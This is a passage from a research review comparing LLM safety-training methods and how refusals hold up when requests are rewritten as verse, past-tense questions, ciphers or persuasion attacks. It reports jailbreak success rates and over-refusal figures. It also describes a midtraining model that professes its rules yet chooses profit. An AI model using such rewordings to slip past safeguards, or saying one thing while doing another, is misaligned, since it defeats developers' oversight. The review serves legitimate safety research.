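Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, came closest to comparing the two methods. They used reinforcement learning to train two versions of PaLM 2 XS, a small, long-outdated Google model. The reward model for one version learned from human harmlessness labels that Anthropic had collected for its early assistant, and the reward model for the other learned from labels by a much larger model, PaLM 2 L. On prompts held out from training, people judged 88% of replies harmless with machine labels, 76% with human labels and 64% before reinforcement learning.

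The source of the labels was the only intended difference, so the result is good evidence that machine labels can teach harmlessness at least as well as human ones. But the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the experiment did not test prompts that differed from the training data in style or topic. A model that refused everything would also have scored 100%. The researchers left out the stage in which the model criticises and revises its replies, so they tested only part of Constitutional AI.

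They also tried removing the reward model. In this version, a language model rates each reply from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the score is

Σ i · P(i)

where P(i) is the probability that it gives the rating i. An ordinary reward model learns from replies written by the starting model, so its scores become less reliable as training changes the replies. Direct ratings avoid that. They might also help with unusual requests, because a reward model trained on prose would no longer stand between the labelling model and a couplet about cakes. Lee and colleagues tried direct ratings on summaries and helpfulness, but not on harmlessness.

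### Open replications of Constitutional AI

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, ran both stages of Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B, with DPO in place of reinforcement learning and GPT-4o as the labelling model. The first stage used 10,000 conversations and the second used 5,000 comparisons. The resulting model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 42% on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, compared with 71% for the same base model trained only to follow instructions. The helpfulness score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was also lower, at 5.46 out of 10 compared with 6.05.

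Zhang didn't test whether the model's refusals hold up when the style of a request changes, or train an RLHF version for comparison. The model would be a poor subject for a style test because it still answers two in five harmful requests. The replication does show how a quirk of machine-written training data can spread to the trained model. Many of the revised replies ended in repeated emojis, and the trained model began repeating whole sentences, such as wishing the user a great day. Zhang suggests that larger models are less prone to this.

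Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested self-criticism without training. They removed the refusal direction from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so that safer replies would have to come from the criticism. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests, criticised its answers and rewrote them. The two Llama-based models improved most. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some criticisms included suggestions for improving a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but added a warning and left the harmful content in place.

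The form of a question also affected how well a model could judge harm. After researchers removed Qwen2.5's refusal direction, the model almost always answered "no" when asked if a situation was wrong, and its score on a test of moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, where chance is about 50%. But it could still identify harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. Constitutional AI uses open-ended criticism in its first stage and multiple choice in its second, so a model might be unreliable in one and competent in the other. However, removing the refusal direction probably caused much of Qwen's difficulty in judging harm, and the researchers didn't vary the style of the harmful requests.

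Bell and colleagues also trained an Olmo-3-7B model with Constitutional AI as a baseline. Their own method outperformed it on principles and subjects left out of training.

### PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO

Other researchers have kept the base model fixed and changed how it learns from preferences. RLHF usually relies on an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for its reinforcement learning stage. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared PPO with DPO and two related methods. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single replies marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning with a comparison of two replies, and its loss is

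L_SFT − λ log σ(log[odds(y_better | x) / odds(y_worse | x)])

The first term rewards imitating the better reply, and the second, weighted by λ, rewards making it more likely than the worse one. The odds of a reply are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to it. Unlike PPO and DPO, ORPO doesn't use a frozen copy of the starting model to limit how far training moves the model from it.

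The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta model, on ordinary instructions. They then trained it with each method on a mix of ordinary instructions and safety examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer when replies were generated with little randomness. The first results column uses requests from PKU-SafeRLHF that the model wasn't trained on, and the other two use requests from different datasets.

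| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| Best of 16 replies | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |

PPO and ORPO were about a point apart on the familiar dataset but 50 points apart on DataAdvisor. The training algorithm can therefore greatly affect how far refusals generalise, even when results on familiar requests are nearly the same. Janiak and colleagues suspect that ORPO generalised poorly because part of its loss is ordinary imitation.

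The new datasets differ in source and topic but not systematically in style, so the ranking might change for verse. Janiak and colleagues also acknowledge that clearly out-of-distribution safety data is hard to find, since most safety datasets try to cover many kinds of harm. None of the methods refused more than 2.2% of ordinary requests in these low-randomness tests, but those requests weren't chosen to look harmful. With PPO, the researchers had to limit how far the model drifted from its starting point, because false refusals rose steeply when it drifted further.

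The last row of the table comes from a model with no safety training, which wrote 16 replies to each request. The reply scored highest by the reward model from the PPO run was kept. With more randomness, 91.3% of the model's single replies to DataAdvisor requests were harmful, and keeping the highest-scored of 16 reduced this only to 73.9%. If every reply had the same independent chance of being harmful, all 16 would be harmful for just 23% of the requests. So either the safe replies were concentrated on a few requests, or the reward model often scored a harmful reply above the safe ones.

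With the same reward model and conditions, PPO reached 2.0%. Its refusals evidently carried over from the training prompts to requests where choosing among the original model's replies helped little. This is encouraging for RLHF, though the result concerns new topics rather than new input styles.

### How the method changes refusal inside the model

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) examined whether the training method also changes how a model produces a refusal. They trained three base models with SFT, with SFT on replies that first reason about whether the request is safe, and with ORPO.

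The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and the over-refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests in elaborate disguises. The StrongREJECT test combined direct requests with six types of attack, including role-play, a letter cipher and text with the vowels removed.

| Base model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | Over-refusal |
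|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
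| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO did best against attacks here, which is compatible with its poor results on LLaMA-7B because Nguyen and colleagues didn't test PPO or DPO. But ORPO was also trained on different data. The two SFT versions used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety examples. ORPO needs a worse reply for every prompt, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 examples from BeaverTails, all of which seem to be safety data. Some of ORPO's advantage could come from this difference in data.

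Comparing SFT with and without reasoning is a cleaner test. Adding reasoning greatly reduced the attack success rate on StrongREJECT for Llama and Gemma, but hardly changed Llama's rate on WildJailbreak. It also reduced over-refusal, though the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases and may have missed refusals phrased as explanations. The attacks include encodings and other tricks as well as changes of style, so the results don't measure sensitivity to style alone.

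All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. In all three base models, the directions for SFT and ORPO stayed closer to each other than to the direction for SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts peaked between layers 22 and 30 under SFT and ORPO and then declined. Under SFT with reasoning, it rose gradually through the network.

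The researchers used activation patching to find which parts of a model caused refusals. This method copies activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and measures the change in its tendency to refuse. They compared attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately.

In Llama trained with SFT, a single attention head near the end of the network had the dominant effect, and it worked against refusal. The effect was −0.33 under SFT, −0.20 with reasoning and −0.15 under ORPO. With reasoning, one late MLP contributed most to refusal, while under ORPO the contribution was spread over several MLPs. Qwen relied mainly on MLPs under all three methods, so the base model matters as well as the training.

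Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to role-play and similar attacks after SFT, which they attribute to reliance on attention heads that respond to particular words. If they are right, some training methods make refusals depend more on wording than others do. But their Gemma results don't fit this explanation well. SFT and ORPO both spread refusal evenly across Gemma's components, yet the attack success rate on StrongREJECT was 31% after SFT and zero after ORPO.

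The measurements are also somewhat unstable. The same Gemma model, run twice under matched conditions, refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts in one run and answered them in the other.

### Style changes in SORRY-Bench

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled test of style in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*. They trained four base models in several ways and tested them on SORRY-Bench, reporting results for its six writing styles separately from its other rewrites. The styles include questions, but not verse or changes of tense.

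Ordinary SFT used 20,000 general instructions. Safety SFT replaced 4,000 of these with harmful requests paired with refusals, and the reasoning versions added explanations written by GPT-4o. The weighted form of DPO scores a reply's reasoning and final answer separately, then gives more weight to the part where the better and worse replies differ more in harmfulness. The table shows the ASR for Llama-3.1-8B.

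| Training | Original wording | Writing styles | Persuasion | Encodings | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 60.7% | 13.9% | 0.3% | 63.1% |
| Ordinary SFT | 65.7% | 58.4% | 10.1% | 0.2% | 47.6% |
| Safety SFT | 16.8% | 13.9% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary SFT with reasoning | 30.0% | 26.0% | 9.5% | 0.7% | 21.6% |
| Safety SFT with reasoning | 10.2% | 5.8% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
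| DPO | 2.5% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Weighted DPO | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

For all four base models and every kind of training, the average ASR was lower for the six styles than for the original wording. This was true even before post-training, when the models had not yet learned to refuse, so some rewrites probably made the requests harder for the models to understand or answer in full.

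After safety SFT, Llama-3.2-3B had an average ASR of 19.0% on the six styles, below its 21.1% for the original wording. But the standard deviation was 16.0 points, so at least one style must have had an ASR of about 25% or higher. DPO reduced the standard deviation to 0.9 points, but it also reduced the average to 2.1%, which left little room for the styles to differ.

Adding reasoning to the safety SFT replies reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by similar proportions on familiar and unfamiliar wording. Both versions used the same requests, so this comparison isolates the effect of the replies. The table shows each reduction as a share of the ASR without reasoning.

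| Base model | Reduction, original wording | Reduction, writing styles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 77% |

Only Llama-3.1-8B gained noticeably more on the writing styles. In the other three models, reasoning seems to have made refusals more common overall without making them less dependent on style.

Ordinary SFT with reasoning also made the models safer, although its training data contained no harmful requests. This is probably because GPT-4o's explanations for harmless requests began with why the request was safe, which trained the models to check for harm before answering.

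DPO's low rates are harder to attribute to the method itself. Hu and colleagues applied DPO to models that had already had safety SFT, so those models received an extra stage of training. They built the weighted DPO data from WildJailbreak's disguised requests, but they give conflicting descriptions of the plain DPO data. If those data also included disguised requests, prompt variety could explain much of the improvement, as it did when Klerings and colleagues retrained a model on mixed grammatical forms.

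DPO's robustness to style also didn't always extend to other languages. In Mistral-7B, the ASR after DPO was 1.2% for writing styles but 13.4% for translations. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 5.8% and 26.4%. Weighted DPO reduced the rates for translations to 1.7% and 4.1%.

Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, give another reason not to rely on one test. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 7,000 requests involving self-harm, violence, weapons, drugs or sexual crimes, each paired with a refusal that offered support and suggested where to get help. The share of requests the model fulfilled, averaged over 19 of SORRY-Bench's rewrites, fell from 25.4% to zero. But the share of unsafe XSTest prompts it refused also fell, from 59% to 17%.

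The researchers attribute the drop to weak generalisation beyond the five subjects in training. That doesn't explain why the model did so well on SORRY-Bench, since many of its 44 categories of harm are outside those subjects. The two tests used different judge models, and XSTest's may have counted some supportive replies as answers. That would be consistent with the fall in the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts, from 13.2% to 3.6%. Whatever the cause, a perfect score across 19 rewrites didn't guarantee a good score on a different set of requests.

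### Rewarding safe answers

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers changed what the reward measures. They argue that refusal training is brittle because it makes the model decide from the request whether to answer fully or refuse. In their example, OpenAI's o3 model gave technical details about igniting a firework composition when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a request for the same details that sounded more suspicious.

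Safe-completion training bases the reward on the reply instead:

r = h × s

where h measures helpfulness and s measures safety, both from 0 to 1. Suppose the developer who wants no cake recipes trains on the couplet about buttered tins. A full recipe breaks the rules, so s is 0 and the reward is 0 however helpful the recipe is. A flat refusal is safe but not very helpful, so it might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A reply that talks about the history of baking and suggests a fruit salad might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

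Yuan and colleagues compared this with refusal training in two models similar to o4-mini. The models had the same architecture, pretraining and amount of safety training, and differed only in their approach to safety. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each.

The safe-completion model was safer than the comparison model on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by over a point on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and alternatives instead of flatly refusing. Its unsafe replies tended to be less harmful. An ASR that counts every unsafe reply equally would not reflect that improvement.

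Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's safety rules compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time, the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30% of the time, and the two equally helpful the rest of the time.

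The dual-use result is the most relevant to style, since verse or a historical framing can also make a user's intent less clear. But those prompts were naturally ambiguous, and the researchers didn't rewrite malicious requests to see if the model treated the original and the rewrite alike. A direct test would give both models the same request in prose, in verse and in the past tense. OpenAI also used safe-completion training for GPT-5, but GPT-5 differs from o3 in so many other ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training.

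In principle, training should depend less on how a request is worded if it judges the model's answer. Under refusal training, if a developer mislabels the couplet as harmless, the model gets a reward for giving the recipe. With safe completions, the model gets no reward for the recipe as long as the judge recognises it. RLHF and Constitutional AI can have the same advantage, since their labellers also see the replies.

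The wording can still affect the reward, because OpenAI's safety and helpfulness judges both receive the prompt. The rules for judging a reply also depend on the prompt's category of harm, so if a poem is assigned to the wrong category, the reply could be misjudged. Some dependence on wording is deliberate, since OpenAI's policy calls for a refusal when a user states an intention to hurt someone, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

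A better reward also can't make up for missing prompts. If the training data contains no requests in verse, the judges never score a reply to one.

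## Training models to reason from written rules

Developers can also handle requests that the training data doesn't cover by teaching a model the rules themselves and having it work through them before it answers. OpenAI introduced this method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024 and used it to train its o-series models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. In OpenAI's tests, the method made disguised requests less effective. Requests reworded as past-tense questions still bypassed refusals in the two early o-series models that outsiders tested.

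### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes failed refusals partly to earlier training that required models to respond immediately, even to borderline requests, and to infer the rules from large sets of labelled examples without reading the rules themselves.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, without safety data. For each prompt, already sorted by type of harm, it adds the relevant policy to the model's background instructions. Suppose the prompt is the couplet about buttered tins, and the cake developer's policy forbids quantities and oven temperatures but allows history. The model might reason that the couplet is a request for a layer cake recipe, that the policy forbids recipes, and that it should decline. A judge model with access to the policy then filters out poor examples.

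Next, OpenAI deletes the policy from the background instructions but keeps the reasoning that cites it. It fine-tunes the model on the prompt, the reasoning and the reply, so the model has to learn the policy to reproduce the reasoning. Finally, it runs reinforcement learning with a reward model that has access to the policy. People don't write or label any of the replies.

The original Constitutional AI used written principles to guide revisions and labels, then trained the model only on those results, without the criticisms that led to the revisions. Deliberative alignment trains the model to write the equivalent of those criticisms whenever it answers. The two methods are more alike in the reinforcement learning stage, where both use a model to apply written standards. Anthropic now also trains Claude on documents about its constitution, so the contrast applies mainly to the 2022 method.

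Deliberative alignment also depends on its training prompts, but the hope is that reasoning carries over to new styles better than a habit of refusing does. A model that has learned to work out what a user is asking for in prose may do the same when the request is in verse.

### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI reports that, compared with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1 gave fewer harmful answers to the disguised requests in StrongREJECT without refusing more of the harmless requests in XSTest that resemble harmful ones. These models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Deliberative Alignment* that o1 did somewhat better when it had more computing power for reasoning, which is more direct evidence that the reasoning helps.

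OpenAI also reports strong generalisation to out-of-distribution requests, but its worked example is a request encoded in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The user asks for help avoiding the police. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message into plain English, checks it against the policy and refuses. StrongREJECT also includes encodings, along with role-play and other tricks. OpenAI's announcement gives no results for requests rewritten as verse or in a different tense or tone.

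A model that correctly refuses harmful requests written in a cipher may not refuse them when only their style changes. It has to decode a ROT13 request into plain words before it can answer, but it can answer a past-tense question like "How did people bake layer cakes?" without working out what the user is in effect requesting.

Mowshowitz thinks most jailbreaks would fail if a model worked out what the user was really asking and then checked that against its policy. But he points out that OpenAI's tests used attacks designed for models without this training. New attacks could target the model's reasoning.

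Independent evidence supports the claim that ordinary refusal training leaves useful knowledge unused. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) found that when refusal-trained models faced unfamiliar attacks, the best of several replies became considerably safer as the number of replies grew. The models could therefore produce safe replies but didn't do so reliably. The paper attributes this to superficial shortcuts learned in refusal training. It reports that its own method, which trains models to reason from guidelines, made them much more resistant to unfamiliar attacks.

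### Past-tense questions and o1

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two early o-series models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on the same 100 requests they had used for GPT-4o, again with up to 20 attempts per request. The table compares these two models with OpenAI's models of the time that didn't reason before answering.

| Model | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge | Future tense, Llama-3 judge |
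|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 66% | 42% | 25% |
| o1-mini | 84% | 50% | 45% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 65% | 61% | 47% |
| o1-preview | 78% | 50% | 56% | 42% |

The o1 models were hardly safer than the others according to the GPT-4 judge. The Llama-3 judge, which scores replies on specific harmful detail, put their attack success rates on past-tense questions about 15 points lower. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's observation that many of the replies were too generic to help an attacker much. They conclude that reasoning made o1's answers less informative but didn't make refusals much more common. Neither judge's ratings showed a consistent benefit on future-tense questions.

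o1's input filters may account for some of the 15 points. They blocked an average of 27% of past-tense requests, which would leave about 15 of the 20 attempts. Success rates on the other models had often levelled off after ten attempts, so losing five probably made little difference, unless the filters blocked nearly every version of certain requests.

When an attack on o1 succeeded, the summary of its reasoning typically mentioned that the request might be harmful, but o1 often answered anyway because the question was about the past. A summary may leave out part of the reasoning, but this looks like the pattern found inside open models, where the model detects the harm and still doesn't refuse.

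A written policy may even give the model a reason to answer. The cake developer's policy allows history, so a model asked "How did people bake layer cakes?" can correctly conclude that it may reply. To follow the policy, it must also keep quantities and oven temperatures out of the reply, and classifying the question can't ensure that.

### Reasoning models and verse

The poetry experiment by Bisconti and colleagues includes several models that reason before they answer. The table compares three of them, each with another model from the same developer.

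| Developer | Model | Prose prompts | Converted poems | Hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | 6.8% | 64.7% | 75% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking (reasoning) | 5.3% | 39.0% | 75% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 8.8% | 76.7% | 95% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 13.3% | 67.6% | 85% |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large | 20.8% | 69.4% | 85% |
| Mistral AI | Magistral Medium (reasoning) | 22.9% | 77.2% | 95% |

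The Kimi models provide the best evidence that reasoning helps with verse. They did about equally well on prose, but K2 Thinking gave far fewer unsafe replies to the converted poems, at 39%. But on the hand-written poems, both models gave unsafe replies to 15 of 20. With so few poems, K2 Thinking's true rate of unsafe replies to poems like these could be from 51% to 91%. It could still have a modest advantage over the other model on them, but its rate is unlikely to be as low as 39%.

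K2 Thinking was also one of the three judges, so leniency towards its own replies could have lowered its rate a little.

DeepSeek-R1's result is harder to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models only need to understand the poem. R1 had written the converted poems from the prose versions, yet it gave unsafe replies to 68% of them when it received them as requests. It did slightly better than Chat V3.1 on these poems but worse on prose. Magistral did worse than Mistral Large on all three sets, though the two models may differ in many ways besides reasoning.

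None of these pairs tests deliberative alignment. Bisconti and colleagues don't say how any of the models learned to reason, and a model trained to reason about mathematics or code might use that ability to work out how to fulfil the poem's request. OpenAI's GPT-5 models did much better on the converted poems, but training models to reason about written rules is only one of several safety methods OpenAI has used.

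### Rules, cases and plain refusals

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested deliberative alignment on small open models. They examined whether a model reasons better from a long list of rules or from a short rule with example cases. For the cake developer, a case might describe a teacher asking why sponge rises, then explain why the model should answer.

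They first put the rules or cases into the prompt without training. They then fine-tuned models on 500 harmful requests, each paired with a flat refusal, reasoning from long rules, or reasoning from a short rule and cases. The table gives the ASR under two attacks. PAIR repeatedly rewrites a request, and the tested version of PAP misrepresents the request's purpose. Deepthought-8B is a reasoning model, unlike Llama-3-8B.

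| Method | Llama-3-8B, PAIR | Llama-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Long rules in the prompt | 78.3% | 62.3% | 55.8% | 26.9% |
| Short rule and cases in the prompt | 72.2% | 55.6% | 48.4% | 19.8% |
| Trained on flat refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Trained on reasoning from long rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
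| Trained on reasoning from a short rule and cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Prompting Llama to reason about safety made it much easier to attack, although it still refused almost all direct requests. Jin and colleagues think that long rules draw a model's attention to the harms they name and away from others. But the short rule with cases also raised Llama's ASR sharply, so length can't be the whole explanation. The same prompts made Deepthought safer, which suggests that a model needs some skill at reasoning to benefit from rules.

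Cases gave better results than long rules in every column. Among the trained models, those taught to refuse without reasoning had the lowest attack success rate in three of the four attack tests, but they also refused many harmless XSTest prompts. In this experiment, reasoning did more to preserve helpfulness than to stop attacks.

The training stage left out the reinforcement learning in OpenAI's method. Jin and colleagues later added it in case-augmented deliberative alignment. The model writes its own reasoning about harmful requests, with a short rule and relevant cases in the prompt, and training rewards it for refusing and for reasoning well. They report better resistance to attacks and less over-refusal. Neither PAP nor PAIR tests style alone, because PAP changes the stated purpose of a request and PAIR can change almost anything about it.

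### Checking a draft

Deliberative alignment, as OpenAI describes it, has the model reason before it answers. Bell and colleagues introduced Reflect-Reasoning, in which the model first writes a draft, then criticises it against a list of principles in its prompt and writes a final version, all in one pass. This resembles the first stage of Constitutional AI, except that the model still does it after training.

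Training has two phases. In the first, the model imitates examples in which it wrote the draft and a larger model, GPT-4.1, wrote the criticism and revision. Two-thirds of these examples revise the draft and the rest keep it, so the model also trains on drafts that need no change. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards final versions that improve on the draft. It also rewards drafts that are better than the original model's replies, because otherwise the model could earn a reward by writing a bad draft and fixing it.

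Bell and colleagues trained five models, with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters, on prompts that each came with a random selection of principles, so that the models would learn to apply whatever list they received. In tests on principles left out of training, a judge model rated the trained models' replies better than those of models given the principles only in their prompts in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. The advantage extended to medical and financial principles, although training had covered neither field.

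Reflect-Reasoning beat a Constitutional AI version of Olmo-3-7B, but the comparison favored it because Constitutional AI trains a model on a fixed set of principles and doesn't teach it to apply new ones. The comparison varied the principles, including some about being friendly or easy to understand, but it didn't test style by rewriting the same harmful requests as poems or past-tense questions. Under adversarial prompts, the trained models refused about as often as before training, though they more often explained their refusals and offered alternatives.

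Checking a draft could still help against changes of style. If the model misses the request in the couplet and starts to write a recipe, the draft contains quantities and an oven temperature that the model can identify when it criticizes the draft. A company would have to hide the draft from the user, who could otherwise read the recipe above the refusal.

### Teaching principles before fine-tuning

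A developer can also train a model on documents about its principles before it learns to act as an assistant, which researchers call alignment midtraining. Anthropic has done this with documents about its constitution, and in its experiments the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning.

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how far such training can be trusted. Their models chose ships for trade routes and could either follow a fictional charter of rules or pick the most profitable ship. The team first trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 choices where the charter and profit favoured the same ship, so the examples didn't show which of the two mattered.

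When the charter and profit later favoured different ships, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The documents had therefore determined a choice that the fine-tuning left open. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. The two versions of the model were hard to tell apart in conversation, since both gave answers that showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making money.

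In another experiment, the documents covered all seven of the charter's rules, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The largest model tested followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. A smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the team replaced documents that showed models obeying those two rules with documents that only described the rules.

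OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports similarly discouraging results. The effects of training a model on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI.

Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of leading companies, and their ships are unrelated to refusals. The parallel with style is still worrying. A model might have learned that it shouldn't give out cake recipes, but a few training examples in which it answers a disguised request could outweigh what it learned. Mislabelled poems could supply such examples.

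### Restating, recalling or checking

Reasoning could make refusals more robust because the model restates the request in plain terms, recalls the rule, or gets another chance to catch a harmful answer. The experiments don't separate these effects, but they make some more likely than others.

Restating the request in plain words clearly matters for ciphers, and it may explain why K2 Thinking did better on the converted poems. Verse often replaces the explicit words that help trigger a refusal, and a model could recover them as it reasons. When Panda and Rai had a separate model rewrite emotional requests neutrally, far fewer of the requests succeeded, although the rewriting may also have removed some of the harm. But restating can't be enough for past-tense questions, because o1 often recognised the possible harm and answered anyway.

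Restating may also depend on the form of the reasoning. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* notes that reasoning models learn to reason in the language of the prompt, so safety training with only English reasoning may not prepare them for other languages. Translating the reasoning as well closed the gap in BlueDot's experiment, though BlueDot presents this explanation as an interpretation. An English poem should cause less trouble, since the model would presumably still reason about it in English prose.

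Recalling the rule is the weakest explanation. Long rules did worse than a short rule with cases, and flat refusals, which cite no rule, often stopped more attacks than either. Baines and colleagues also found that a model trained on the charter sometimes quoted it word for word in its reasoning and then chose profit. A model must know the rule to apply it to something new, but it may still not act on it.

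A further check, on the draft reply, fits the o1 results best. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the break between reasoning and answer works like a filter on the output, which would explain why o1 still replied to past-tense questions but revealed less. If so, reasoning about the request may matter less than reasoning about the reply. For the cake developer, the most useful step would be training the model to check its draft for quantities and oven temperatures, whether the user wrote a command, a question about the past or a couplet.
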